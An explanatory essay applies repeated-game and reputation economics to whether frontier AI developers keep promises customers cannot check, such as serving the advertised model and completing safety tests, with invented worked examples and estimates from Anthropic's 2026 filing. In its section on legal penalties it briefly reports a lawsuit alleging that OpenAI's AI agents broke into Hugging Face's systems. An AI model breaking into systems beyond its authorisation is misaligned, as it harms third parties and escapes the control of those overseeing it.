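# Can reputation hold frontier AI developers to their promises? Repeated-game theory and its limits

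## How repeated dealing can enforce a promise

Repeated-game theory is the part of economics that studies people and firms who deal with each other repeatedly. One of its central results is that a firm may keep a promise no court will enforce, because customers who catch it cheating will take their future business elsewhere, and that business can be worth more than anything the firm gains by cheating today. This is how a firm's concern for its reputation can enforce a promise. Whether the same mechanism can hold frontier AI developers to their word is a newer question. These companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, train models at or near the limit of current capability, and many of their promises concern things that customers cannot inspect.

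Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three software faults that made Claude, the company's family of AI models, give worse answers to some users during August and early September of that year. It includes the assurance that "We never reduce model quality due to demand, time of day, or server load." A company might be tempted to break such a promise because running a large model is expensive, and when too many requests arrive at once, it could quietly pass some of them to a weaker version. Customers see only the text of the answers, and a poor answer doesn't prove that they were given a weaker model, since good models give poor answers too. Anthropic attributed the whole episode to bugs, and its customers had to trust that explanation.

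A breach here means a developer breaking a promise that customers or the public cannot immediately check. Examples include serving a weaker model than advertised and skipping a promised safety test.

### A single sale

Suppose a buyer and a seller meet only once. Rasmusen (2005), in the textbook chapter *Reputation and Repeated Games with Symmetric Information*, gives each side two choices. The seller delivers high or low quality, and the buyer, who cannot see the quality when deciding, buys or stays away. Each cell below lists the seller's payoff first and the buyer's second, in arbitrary units.

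| | Buyer buys | Buyer stays away |
|---|---|---|
| **Seller delivers high quality** | 5, 5 | 0, 0 |
| **Seller delivers low quality** | 10, −5 | 0, 0 |

If the buyer buys, the seller makes 10 by cheating and 5 by being honest. If the buyer stays away, the seller's choice makes no difference. So the seller never does worse by planning to cheat, and sometimes does better. The buyer can work this out, expects low quality, and stays away, so both get 0 when each could have had 5.

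Rasmusen calls this a one-sided prisoner's dilemma. In the ordinary version each player would like to exploit the other, but here only the seller would. The buyer would happily trade with an honest seller forever, and stays away only to avoid being cheated. An assurance from the seller doesn't help, because a seller that intended to cheat would give the same assurance.

### The same sale every month

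Now suppose the sale repeats every month with no fixed end, and buyers learn at the end of each month what quality they got. They buy as long as the seller has always delivered high quality, and after a single lapse they never buy from it again. Game theorists call this rule the grim trigger.

Whether repeated dealing can enforce a promise depends on how much the seller values future profits. The discount factor, δ, is the value today of one unit of profit that arrives next month. It lies between 0 and 1, and is close to 1 for a patient seller. An honest seller earns 5 every month, which is worth 5 + 5δ + 5δ² + … today, or 5/(1 − δ). A seller that cheats earns 10 this month and nothing afterwards. Honesty is at least as profitable as cheating when 5/(1 − δ) is at least 10, which means δ is at least 0.5. Rasmusen expresses the same threshold as a discount rate of 100 percent per period. Very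 few businesses discount next month's profits that heavily.

The threat must also be believable, and it is. A seller that has permanently lost its customers has no reason to spend money on quality, and buyers who expect low quality have no reason to return. Such long grudges do occur. Rasmusen gives the example of the Soviet Union, which in 1988 paid off debts about seventy years old so that the Swiss authorities would not block a new bond issue.

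Software customers are more forgiving than Swiss creditors, but some do leave. After Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, got worse in the spring of 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that several users said they had cancelled their subscriptions, and that a senior AI executive at the chip maker AMD had called the tool "unusable for complex engineering tasks". These are anecdotes, with no count of how many users left or came back, but they show some buyers acting roughly as the theory requires.

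Rasmusen shows that a constant chance of the game ending each period does little damage to cooperation, because it works like a somewhat higher discount rate. But if everyone knows in advance which month is the last, cooperation fails from the start. The seller will cheat in the final month, so it has nothing to lose by cheating in the month before, and the same reasoning applies all the way back to the first sale.

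### Honest dealing is one outcome among many

When a seller is patient and buyers are watchful, honesty can last, but so can many other outcomes. For example, if buyers expect low quality whatever the seller does, the seller gains nothing from providing high quality, and the market can stay at low quality permanently. This is an equilibrium, meaning that neither side would gain by changing its plan alone.

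*Reputation Effects* (Mailath 2007) illustrates how wide the range of equilibrium outcomes can be. In its example, one firm faces a long line of customers, each of whom buys once and can see how the firm treated earlier customers. The firm averages a profit of 2 per period if it always makes an effort and customers always choose the expensive product, and 1 if it never makes an effort and they always choose the cheap one. Once the discount factor δ reaches one half, every average between 1 and 2 is possible in some equilibrium. Economists call the general result the folk theorem. Rasmusen concludes that it is meaningless to claim that a particular behaviour arises in equilibrium when the game has no end. Anyone who predicts honesty therefore needs a further reason to expect that equilibrium over the others.

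This limits what an outsider can conclude about a company from the arithmetic, though the arithmetic can still rule out reputation as a sufficient deterrent. The grim trigger is the heaviest punishment buyers can inflict. If cheating is profitable even against this punishment, no milder response from customers will deter it, so a reputation for good quality cannot be what keeps a purely profit-minded seller honest. If cheating is unprofitable, it follows only that honesty could last, provided customers expect it and act when it fails.

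### What the buyer can see

All of this assumed that buyers find out at the end of the month what they got, but often they don't. If the buyers in Rasmusen's table need a year to notice, a cheating seller collects 10 a month for twelve months before the customers disappear. Honesty then pays only if δ is at least 0.944 (the twelfth root of one half), so the highest monthly discount rate at which the seller stays honest drops from 100 percent to about 6 percent. If buyers never notice, cheating is more profitable however patient the seller is.

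Economists classify goods by how easily buyers can judge their quality. Phillip Nelson distinguished qualities that a buyer can inspect before purchase, such as the style of a dress, from "experience qualities", which the buyer cannot determine beforehand. Wine is a standard experience good. Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, added credence goods, whose quality the buyer may be unable to judge even after using them. Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, open their survey with the familiar advice to ask the mechanic to leave the replaced part in the trunk of the car. The driver can tell whether the car runs, but not whether it needed the new part.

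Some credence goods are even harder to judge because buyers are paying for how the goods were produced. A person can eat tuna for a lifetime without learning whether the fishing boats killed dolphins.

Everyday model quality is harder for users to judge than wine but easier than car repair. Users do notice when it falls. In 2025 they began complaining in early August, when the first fault affected about 0.8 percent of requests to one model. That share reached 16 percent in the worst hour of 31 August. But Anthropic found the early complaints hard to distinguish from the usual ones, and its own tests missed the problem, so it began investigating only late in the month. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributes a similar decline the next spring to three product changes made between 4 March and 16 April, and reports that neither staff use nor internal tests reproduced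 the problem at first. Since the company itself can need weeks to establish that quality has dropped, a customer is unlikely to do so in a day.

Customers also see declines that never happened. A study by Zihan Chen, Di Zhu and Lei Nico Zheng, described in Rzeczpospolita's *ChatGPT kiedyś odpowiadał lepiej?*, analyzed more than 1.2 million votes on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare answers from two unnamed models. For pairs of models that had not changed, the share of voters who marked both answers as bad rose by 1.71 percentage points a month as people became harder to please. The votes date from May 2023 to August 2024, so the pace may differ now, but a customer's feeling that a model "used to be better" is weak evidence of a broken promise.

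Mailath uses a restaurant to show how much money false alarms cost an honest firm. Diners can taste the meal but can't watch the cook, and a careful cook sometimes produces a bad meal. Diners must still punish bad meals occasionally, or the threat is empty. Suppose, with invented frequencies, that careful cooking yields a good meal nine times in ten and careless cooking five times in ten. Mailath's formula then puts the best average profit at 1.75, compared with 2 if diners could observe the cook perfectly. If careless cooking yields a good meal eight times in ten, the best average profit falls to 1, the same as the restaurant would earn by never trying. So a noisy signal can wipe out the gain from being honest even when customers are attentive and the firm is patient.

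The wording of the promises is a further difficulty. Anthropic's 2025 assurance ruled out lowering quality because of demand or server load, but a customer who correctly spots a drop can't see the reason for it. The 2026 update has similar wording: "We never intentionally degrade our models". Yet in one of the three changes it describes, Anthropic deliberately lowered the tool's default reasoning effort to make replies faster. Anthropic told users about the change inside the product, let them switch back, and later called it the wrong tradeoff. Whether that counts as intentional degradation depends on how one reads the sentence, and customers who read a promise differently will find it hard to act together to punish a breach.

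Billing is closer to a pure credence good. Developers charge by the token, a fragment of text a few letters long, and only the provider sees the tokens as the model generates them. *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models* (2025) points out that a provider could bill seven tokens for a phrase the model produced in four without the customer knowing. The paper gives no evidence that any particular company has done this. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (2025) adds that a growing number of small providers have less reputation to lose, which implies that reputation should restrain large developers more.

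Promises about safety precautions are among the hardest for customers to check, because nobody can tell by using a model whether its developer ran the tests it promised before release. If the developer skipped them and nothing went wrong, customers may never find out.

Laboratory evidence suggests that the difference matters in practice. Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011), in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, had 936 participants trade in an artificial market in which sellers knew what buyers needed and buyers did not. Making sellers liable for insufficient quality strongly influenced how well the market worked, but letting buyers recognise sellers they had dealt with before had little effect. Earlier experiments by Huck, Lünser and Tyran, which Dulleck and colleagues review, had found that reputation helped with experience goods. The comparison with AI is loose in both directions. Participants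 knew only their own history with a seller, whereas Claude users share their experiences in public. But participants could at least see whether their problem had been solved, while customers have no such sign that a safety test took place.

### Two things called reputation

Economists use the word "reputation" for two different ideas, and conflating them causes much confusion. In the monthly sale above, reputation is a stream of profit that the seller would lose by cheating. Everybody knows that the seller is strategic and keeps its promise only while doing so is profitable, so buyers learn nothing new from a long honest record. Klein and Leffler's 1981 model of product quality, which supplies the condition for keeping a promise, uses this idea of reputation. Mailath and Samuelson (2013) remark in *Reputations in Repeated Games* that this version of the theory gives customers no reason to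 think a firm more likely to make an effort now, however often it has done so in the past.

The other family of models gives a more natural account of reputation. Customers don't know whether the firm is strategic or committed, meaning that it always keeps its promise. Each time the firm keeps its promise, customers think it a little more likely to be committed, so a strategic firm may behave well to pass for a committed one. If the firm is patient enough, even a slight suspicion that it is committed can rule out the bad equilibria, which is a large part of the theory's appeal.

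A person assessing an AI company's promise therefore has to consider both how much money the company would lose by breaking it and the company's character, which its balance sheet doesn't show.

### From product safety to AI policy

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), all then at OpenAI, applied this reasoning to AI policy in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*. They drew on a claim from the economics of product safety that a company should come to see safety as in its own interest if it expects to deal for a long time with customers and regulators who reward safety. They then gave reasons to doubt that this would be enough for AI. Customers cannot judge the safety of a complex model, just as passengers cannot judge aviation software. Waiting for failures to show whether a model is safe is dangerous when a failure may be irreversible. Some of the harm falls on people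 who never bought the product and so cannot stop buying it. And if progress is very fast, responsible development may look more like a one-shot game than a repeated one.

Most of the paper concerns a different game, in which rival companies tempt each other to cut corners on safety, and the customers' threat to leave takes up only a few pages. Askell and colleagues also treated companies as driven by profit alone, while saying that they did not find this plausible. They called it a worst case, and warned that treating companies that way can make it come true. The paper is now mainly of historical interest, because in 2019 no frontier developer sold a chatbot to the public and there was little customer trust to put a price on. There is now, so the quantities in the argument can at least be estimated. For a given developer and a given promise, the work runs as follows:

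1. State the promise exactly, and work out when keeping it pays.
2. Measure the profit that the developer earns only because customers trust it.
3. Choose the rate at which it marks down future profit, including the chance that the relationship ends anyway.
4. Estimate the chance that customers discover a breach.
5. Estimate how much business leaves once they do.
6. Check for a last round, or for a prize larger than the reputation.
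7. Allow for doubt about whether the developer is a committed or a strategic type.
8. Judge which of its acts a strategic developer would find too costly to imitate.
9. Treat large business customers separately, since they negotiate their own terms.
10. Work out how much of the blame for a breach would land on the rest of the industry.
11. Compare the largest penalty that customers and others could impose with the largest harm that a breach could cause.

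## State the promise and work out when keeping it pays

A developer that promises to "take safety seriously" can do almost anything without clearly breaking its word. The first step is therefore to restate the pledge specifically enough that someone could show it had been broken. That means identifying who promised what to whom, what the developer would save by breaking the promise, and who would notice.

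A dispute from September 2026 is largely about wording. According to Capital's *OpenAI, acuzată că a încălcat de mai multe ori legea AI*, a Romanian news report, OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework in May. In it, the company promised to rate every new model for four risks: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. Each rating runs from one to three and determines which protections OpenAI will apply. The Midas Project, an organisation that accuses OpenAI of breaking a California AI safety law, says the company published no such ratings for its three major releases since then: the preview of GPT-5.6, GPT-5.6 itself and GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI replies that it complies with the law. It assessed the models under a different system, its Preparedness Framework, which the Midas Project says has no separate assessment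 for loss of control.

Part of this disagreement is about what OpenAI promised. If it promised only to assign ratings, outsiders can't tell whether it did, because the ratings could be in an internal document. If it promised to publish them, anyone can check. It's also unclear whether an assessment under another framework counts. None of this shows that OpenAI skipped a test, but nobody can estimate the consequences of a breach without first defining what would count as one.

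Two promises serve as examples throughout. The first is to serve the advertised model. Under Anthropic's 2025 assurance, whether lowering quality was a breach depended on the company's reasons. A version that prohibits any unannounced switch, whatever the reason, is easier to test. Under that version, the 2026 change to Claude Code's default reasoning effort was not a breach, because Anthropic announced it. The second promise is to complete safety tests before releasing a model.

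| | **Serving the advertised model** | **Completing safety tests before release** |
|---|---|---|
| **What the developer promises** | Every request sent to a named model goes to that model, with the same settings, unless the developer announces a change | The developer runs every test on a published list before release, and publishes the results with their dates |
| **To whom** | Paying customers | Customers and the public |
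| **What it gains from a breach** | Lower running costs, plus sales it can make with the computing power it frees | An earlier release, plus the cost of the tests |
| **Who could notice** | Customers who repeat the same test questions, outside researchers, staff | Staff, outside testers, anyone who compares the published results with the list |

The gain from breach, G, can recur or come once. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer passes a billion requests a month to a weaker model and saves 5 cents on each. G is then $50 million a month for as long as the breach lasts. Suppose instead that skipping tests lets the developer release a new model a month early, and that the new model brings in $300 million more profit a month than the old one. G is then a one-time gain of about $300 million, far more than the developer saves on testers' salaries.

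### Why a price equal to cost invites cheating

Whether keeping such promises pays depends on how much a developer earns from trust. Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, worked out how much is enough for ordinary products. They assumed that no court enforces promises about quality and that managers care only about wealth. They also gave customers a great advantage by assuming that buyers tell each other about quality at no cost, so a firm that cheats one buyer loses all of them by the next period.

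Even with customers this well informed, a firm will always cheat if competition has pushed its price down to the cost of providing good service. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that good service costs the firm $10 a month per customer, poor service costs $6, and the price is $10. An honest firm earns no profit in any month. A firm that cheats earns $4 per customer this month and then loses its customers, but it gives up no future profit because honest service would have earned none. Customers who understand this will pay only $6 and get poor service, even if they would gladly have paid $10 for good service.

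A higher price solves the problem by giving the firm profits to lose. Klein and Leffler call the extra amount a price premium and describe it as "protection money" that customers pay to make the firm perform. The idea is much older than their paper, which quotes Adam Smith's remark that goldsmiths earn more than equally skilled workers because customers entrust them with precious metals.

Their condition is that honesty pays when the present value of the profits a cheating firm would lose exceeds its one-time gain from cheating. They describe this condition as both necessary and sufficient. It is necessary, but it is sufficient only if customers also expect honesty. Rasmusen and Perri (2001), in *Can High Prices Ensure Product Quality*, call it a "pessimistic equilibrium" when customers expect every new firm to cheat and buy from none, however high the price.

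Klein and Leffler measure the premium against costs that a firm could recover by shutting down. AI developers spend heavily on training a model before they sell any of its answers, and that money doesn't come back if customers leave, so it doesn't count as a cost in this comparison. A developer that reports a loss can therefore still have a large monthly profit to protect. Spending on the next model does count, because a developer could avoid it by giving up the business.

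### Whether a high enough price always exists

A higher price also makes cheating more attractive, since a cheating firm collects it too. The cheating firm may sell more units than an honest one would, because poor quality is cheaper to make. Klein and Leffler had to show that at some price the honest firm still earns more.

Suppose an honest firm would sell 100 units each period and the interest rate is 5 percent per period. Raising the price by $1 brings the honest firm another $100 at the end of every period, which is worth $2,000 today. A cheating firm collects the extra dollar for only one period, so it would have to sell 2,100 units in that period to gain as much. If it would sell fewer than that, each price increase adds more to the value of honesty than to the value of cheating, and a high enough price makes honesty the better choice.

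Klein and Leffler think this requirement is easy to meet. When they simulated different cost patterns, the cases where no price was high enough were generally those where a cheating firm would expand its output enormously, often by a factor of many thousands. They expect most producers' costs to climb steeply well before output grows that much. They make an exception for money, because printing more of it costs almost nothing. An issuer that cheated could expand output enormously, and governments generally supply money instead.

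AI falls somewhere in between. A weaker model still needs chips to run, but fewer of them. If it needed a tenth of the computing power, a developer short of chips could answer up to ten times as many requests by switching everyone to it. That is well below the limit, which is a hundredfold increase at an interest rate of 1 percent a month. But the extra sales are still part of the gain from breach, so an estimate that counted only the saving on existing requests would be too low.

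### Sunk investment as a hostage

If honest firms earn a steady profit, other firms should enter and compete it away. They can't do so by charging less, because customers know that a firm charging less than the quality-assuring price would gain by cheating. Klein and Leffler argue that firms instead compete by spending money on things that lose their value if customers leave, such as advertising, a sign with the firm's name on it, or a carpet cut to fit one shop. In their equilibrium, this spending equals the present value of the future premiums. They call it a "hostage" and compare it to collateral, because a firm that cheats loses it.

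Klein and Leffler say that sunk costs are irrelevant to what a firm does next, so money already spent cannot by itself keep the firm honest. The prospect of future profits deters cheating. The spending helps customers infer that those profits exist, because the firm would not have spent so much without expecting to earn it back. Klein and Leffler explain in the same way why companies publicise the fees they pay celebrities for endorsements. An assessor therefore shouldn't add a developer's past investments to the future profits it would lose, because that would count the same loss twice.

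An AI developer's investments make a better hostage the less they would be worth to another company. A developer that lost its customers could rent out its chips and recover much of what it spent on them. Klein and Leffler point out that even an asset with a resale value provides some security, since the firm forgoes interest on its money while it looks for a buyer. A trained model is harder to classify. If customers discovered that a developer had been secretly substituting a weaker model, they would distrust the company, but the advertised model would still work and another company could sell it. If they discovered that the developer had skipped the model's safety tests, they might distrust the model whoever sold it. A model could therefore be a better hostage for a promise to run safety tests than for a promise not to substitute a weaker model.

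### How large the premium has to be

Shapiro (1983), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations*, worked out what high-quality goods must cost when buyers cannot judge them before purchase. The earlier working paper, Shapiro (1980), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation*, has the formula in its simplest setting, where each firm makes one unit per period and so cannot expand its output when it cheats:

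premium = interest rate × cost saved by cheating

In the invented example, cheating saves $4 per customer. At an interest rate of 1 percent a month, the premium is 4 cents and the price is $10.04. An honest firm expects to earn the 4 cents every month from next month onwards. That income is worth $4 today, the same amount the firm would save by cheating now.

Shapiro also explains why the premium is no larger. Customers don't yet trust a new firm, so in its first month it has to sell good service at $6, the price of the poor kind, and loses $4. After that it earns 4 cents a month, which is worth $4, so it just breaks even. If the premium were any larger, new firms would profit by entering, so more would enter. An established firm's profits therefore repay the losses it made while building its reputation, and over its whole life it earns only a normal return. Shapiro warns that anyone who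 leaves reputation out of a firm's assets will overestimate its rate of return and may wrongly conclude that it has market power.

The entrant's losses depend on customers distrusting newcomers, and Shapiro treated that distrust as less than fully rational. Rasmusen (1989), in *Product Quality with Information Dissemination and Switching Costs*, disagrees, because if customers believe that any firm charging a high price in its early periods is selling poor quality, firms will behave accordingly and the belief will be correct. In Rasmusen's own model, a fixed cost of entry offsets the profits instead, and firms keep entering until each sells just enough to recover that cost. This may describe frontier AI better than Shapiro's version does, because training a first competitive model is very expensive whether or not customers trust the company. It also makes a young AI company's losses hard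 to interpret, since they may come from spending on research and chips as well as from efforts to win customers' trust.

A premium as small as 4 cents on a $10 service is enough only because every customer notices poor quality within a month and leaves for good. In Shapiro's working paper, which allows for poor quality that goes unnoticed, the interest rate in the formula is divided by the chance that customers notice. If they notice one lapse in ten, the premium rises from 4 cents to 40 cents.

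### The no-breach condition

The same reasoning works for a whole company instead of a single customer, and for customers who are slower to notice and less willing to leave. It needs these quantities:

- **R, the reputation rent:** the monthly profit a developer earns only because customers trust it, and would lose if they did not.
- **G, the gain from breach:** what the developer saves or wins by breaking the promise.
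- **q, the chance of discovery:** the probability that customers know about a breach by the next month.
- **s, the share lost:** the fraction of the reputation rent that disappears once they know.
- **r and h:** the monthly discount rate, and the monthly chance that the relationship ends for some unrelated reason.

The developer discounts next month's profit at the rate r, and there is a chance h that the profit never arrives, so the discount factor δ is (1 − h)/(1 + r). This is equivalent to discounting at a single rate, ρ = (r + h)/(1 − h). A profit of R every month, starting next month, is then worth R/ρ today.

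Suppose the developer breaks its promise for one month only. It gets G immediately, and it still collects this month's reputation rent, because customers don't know yet. With probability q they find out by next month, and the developer then loses s × R in every later month. The expected loss is worth q × s × R/ρ today. If the developer keeps its promise, it gives up G and avoids that loss. So keeping the promise pays when

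G ≤ q × s × R / ρ

This is the no-breach condition. When h is 0 and q and s are 1, it reduces to G ≤ R/r, or R ≥ r × G. The monthly profit from trust must then be at least the interest rate times what the firm would save by cheating. For a firm with one customer, R is the price minus the cost of good service, and G is the cost saved, so this is exactly Shapiro's premium.

A developer that secretly serves a weaker model may intend to continue for as long as it can. Let D be the advantage of doing that over keeping the promise. In the first month the developer gets G and takes on the same expected loss as before. With probability 1 − q nobody finds out, and next month it is in the same position again, with the same advantage D ahead of it. So

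D = G − q × s × R/ρ + (1 − q) × δ × D

Collecting the D terms gives D = (G − q × s × R/ρ) / (1 − (1 − q) × δ). The denominator is always positive, so D is positive exactly when G is greater than q × s × R/ρ. A continuing breach therefore pays under the same condition as a single one, with G measured per month. But continuing a profitable breach increases the gain. If customers have a 10 percent chance each month of finding out, and r is 1 percent, the breach is worth about nine times as much when the developer continues it as when it stops after a month.

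This condition assumes that the developer stops gaining once customers find out. If enough customers stayed for the developer to keep serving the weaker model openly, it would keep part of the saving, and the condition would overstate the incentive to be honest. The condition also assumes that the developer never recovers the lost rent.

### The starting example

In this example, which uses invented numbers, a developer earns a reputation rent of R = $100 million a month and discounts at r = 1 percent a month, or about 12.7 percent a year. Customers always learn of a breach by the next month, and the whole rent then disappears (q = s = 1). The relationship has no chance of ending for any other reason (h = 0).

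The right-hand side of the condition is then $100 million divided by 0.01, or $10 billion. A developer that cares only about profit would keep a promise unless breaking it were worth more than $10 billion. The two invented breaches from earlier are worth far less, at $50 million a month for the substituted model and $300 million for the skipped tests.

For this rent and discount rate, $10 billion is also the most that lost trust could cost the developer, because q and s can't be higher than 1 and h can't be lower than 0. More realistic values reduce the figure. In the invented examples, substituting the weaker model becomes profitable when q × s drops below 0.5 percent, and skipping the tests becomes profitable when it drops below 3 percent. If half the rent would disappear on discovery, for example, skipping the tests is profitable when customers have less than a 6 percent chance of finding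 out. Substitution looks hard to hide that well from millions of users, but a chance of discovery below 6 percent is quite possible for a test that nobody outside the company can observe.

### What the models assume

Klein and Leffler assume that word of mouth is perfect and that customers never forget. They note that forgetful customers, or a steady flow of new and uninformed ones, would increase the gain from cheating and so the premium needed to prevent it. Both are likely in a market that is adding users quickly. But they also point out that a firm expecting its business to grow has more to lose, so customers can trust it at a smaller premium.

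In their model, a firm that cheats also can't come back under a new name. This assumption is reasonable for frontier developers, which can't easily hide who they are, but less so for small companies that resell access to models. Even a large developer might escape some of its bad reputation by releasing a new model, if customers judge each model on its own. Two other assumptions are that the premium survives competition, which is uncertain while AI prices are falling, and that nobody knows in advance when the firm's last period will be.

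Klein and Leffler also assume that customers know what good and poor quality cost to produce. AI developers' customers see the price of a request but not the cost of answering it. Rasmusen and Perri show why that matters. In the earlier example, a price of $10.04 keeps a firm honest if good service costs it $10. If good service costs a second type of firm $12 and poor service still costs $6, that firm would lose $1.96 on every honest sale at $10.04, so it would always cheat. Customers who can't tell the two types apart don't know whether the price will keep a seller honest.

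One way out is a price high enough to keep both types of firm honest. Rasmusen and Perri's formula puts it at $12.06, but customers then pay more and buy less. The other is for the low-cost firm, before it starts, to visibly spend money it can't get back. A high-cost firm that planned to cheat for one month would make $4.04 per customer, so it would not enter if it first had to spend that much. In the 2000 draft of the article, Rasmusen and Perri show that when poor service costs both types the same to provide, this spending also uses up the low-cost firm's entire future profit. This gives Klein and Leffler's idea about advertising a firmer basis. Rasmusen and Perri argue that the idea did not follow from the original model, because customers who already know every firm's costs learn nothing from conspicuous spending, so firms would keep the profit.

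The method fails if the high-cost firm is better than its rival at providing the poor version. Some AI companies may be in that position, since a company that specialises in small, cheap models could be very good at making the poor version and bad at making the good one. Customers would then learn little from heavy spending.

None of this changes the no-breach condition, because the developer knows its own costs and can work out what it would lose by breaking its promise. Customers, however, are less able to tell whether the condition holds. An outside assessor has the same difficulty and has to estimate the reputation rent from whatever the developer discloses.

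Klein and Leffler, like Shapiro, leave out the courts, which is becoming less accurate for safety promises. The California law in the OpenAI dispute requires the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and follow them, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that the state's attorney general sued OpenAI in November 2026 over a July incident in which its AI agents broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. He alleges that OpenAI's safety and security promises were deceptive, and wants a judge to order it to give up any profits from the practices he objects to. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) adds that he relies partly on a state law against "unfair" or "fraudulent" business practices.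 The state still has to prove its case, and OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit singles the company out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

An expected legal penalty goes on the right-hand side of the no-breach condition, next to the lost rent. A $1 million fine would make almost no difference to a developer that could gain $300 million from a breach. An order to hand over the profits could take away most of that gain, if the court could calculate it.

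The law can also directly reduce the gain from cheating. Shapiro found that a minimum quality standard lowers the premium needed to keep firms honest, because a cheating firm can't cut its costs as far. If the law in the earlier example banned any service that cost less than $8 to provide, cheating would save $2 instead of $4, and the premium would fall from 4 cents to 2. However, customers who were content with the $6 service could no longer buy it. A legal duty to run certain basic safety tests would work the same way, provided somebody checked that developers ran them. A developer would gain less by skipping the rest of its promised tests, so a smaller reputation rent would be enough to deter it.

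## Measure the profit that depends on trust

To estimate the reputation rent, R, an assessor has to compare a developer's monthly profit with the profit it would make with the same models, chips and sales channels if customers did not trust it. The accounts show the first amount, but nobody can observe the second until customers stop trusting the developer. The table gives invented figures for both.

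| | Customers trust the developer | Customers do not trust it |
|---|---|---|
| **It has the best model on the market** | $500 million | $400 million |
| **Its model is a few months behind** | $200 million | $150 million |

With the best model, this developer has a reputation rent of $100 million a month, as in the starting example. The $500 million can't be split into a part owed to trust and a part owed to capability, because the two overlap. Losing trust would cost the developer $100 million and falling behind would cost it $300 million, but both together would cost $350 million. So the rent depends on the quality of the model. Once a rival overtakes the developer, the developer has only $50 million a month to lose by breaking a promise, even if customers trust it as much as before.

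### Margin on model access

A developer's profit on the answers it sells gives a rough upper limit for R. The best figures come from Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the prospectus it filed on 26 October before selling shares to the public. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, Anthropic took in $16.29 billion in the first half of 2026 and spent $2.38 billion running Claude for customers. It kept 85 cents of each dollar after those costs, up from 12 cents a year earlier. After marketing and fees to companies that resell Claude, it kept 66 cents, or about $1.8 billion a month.

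Anthropic nevertheless reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the same six months. According to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues, existential risks from AI*, $72.4 billion of that was an accounting charge. Investors held instruments that could convert into shares, and these became more valuable as the company did. Customers' trust doesn't affect that charge, so the headline loss can't be used to estimate R.

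Research spending is harder to deal with, because spending on the next model counts against R while past training costs do not. *Anthropic's S-1*, from OnlyCFO, a newsletter for finance executives, quotes a disclosure that models released in the six months to the end of September brought in over 80 percent of third-quarter revenue. If Anthropic stopped developing models, it would probably lose most of its present sales quickly, so some of its research is closer to a running cost than to an investment. When OnlyCFO counted half of research spending as a cost of sales, a share it calls arbitrary, the 85 percent margin fell to about 55.5 percent.

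Counting nearly every cost lowers the profit much further. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses and $131.7 billion cash pile* gives an operating loss of $693 million for the half-year and an adjusted operating profit of $1.6 billion, or about $270 million a month. So Anthropic's monthly profit in early 2026 was between $270 million and $1.8 billion, depending on how much of its research spending one counts as necessary to stay in business. R is some fraction of that. If the fraction were a tenth, which is only a guess, R would be between $27 million and $180 million a month.

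These averages are already out of date, since Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter exceeded its revenue in the first two quarters combined. Less data is available for OpenAI. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* cites leaked audited accounts showing that OpenAI had revenue of $13.07 billion in 2025 against costs of $34 billion. Those costs cover the whole company, so they can't be used to calculate what OpenAI earns on each answer.

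### Chips and training runs as hostages

The 85 percent margin assumes that a developer stops paying for chips when the customers who used them leave, but Anthropic often could not. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) contrasts Anthropic's obligations to pay for compute with its customers' freedom to leave at any time. Tom's Hardware lists contracts totaling roughly $800 billion, under which Anthropic owes Google at least $114.5 billion by July 2033 and Amazon at least $110 billion by April 2036. Anthropic owes these sums whether or not it uses the chips, and it can leave only if the supplier seriously breaches the contract and fails to fix the breach.

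If Anthropic could neither cancel its chip contracts nor find another use for the chips, it would save nothing on computing when a customer left, and its loss would be closer to the whole dollar of revenue than to 85 cents. Klein and Leffler argue that long supplier contracts that a firm can't easily resell work as collateral for its promises. But the $800 billion should not be added to R, because the contracts matter only by reducing what the developer would save after losing customers.

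This collateral is weaker when the developer has other good uses for the chips, as it does now. Anthropic states in its filing that demand exceeds its computing capacity, so it could give the freed chips to waiting customers or to its own researchers. Companies also rent chips to their rivals. SpaceXAI, which makes the competing Grok models, has agreed to supply Anthropic with up to $120.5 billion of capacity. Chips and data centres are therefore weak collateral while computing power is scarce, and would be stronger collateral in a glut.

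A glut would also reduce the gain from secretly serving a weaker model. This breach frees some of the developer's chips, but that earns it nothing if it must pay for them anyway and has no other work for them. When customers are waiting, it can sell the freed capacity immediately. Scarcity therefore makes this breach more tempting and weakens the collateral against it.

A trained model is harder to repurpose than a chip, but it loses value quickly for reasons unrelated to trust. If most revenue comes from models less than six months old, a developer has little left to lose on a year-old model. The profits still at stake are those from future models, and they are at stake only if customers' distrust carries over from one model to the next.

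### Profit that would survive a loss of trust

Some of a developer's margin comes from sources that a breach would not affect, such as scarce capacity. When demand exceeds capacity, a developer can charge more than its costs even to customers who trust it no more than its competitors, and it can replace some of the customers who leave. The margin from scarcity should shrink as new data centres open.

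Distribution is another source of profit that may not depend on trust. Google and Amazon both resell Claude, and some of their customers may buy it because it comes with a cloud service they already use. The 66-cent margin already excludes the 19 cents of each dollar that Anthropic spends on partner fees and marketing. But if the resellers bring in customers who would stay after a breach, part of that margin also comes from distribution.

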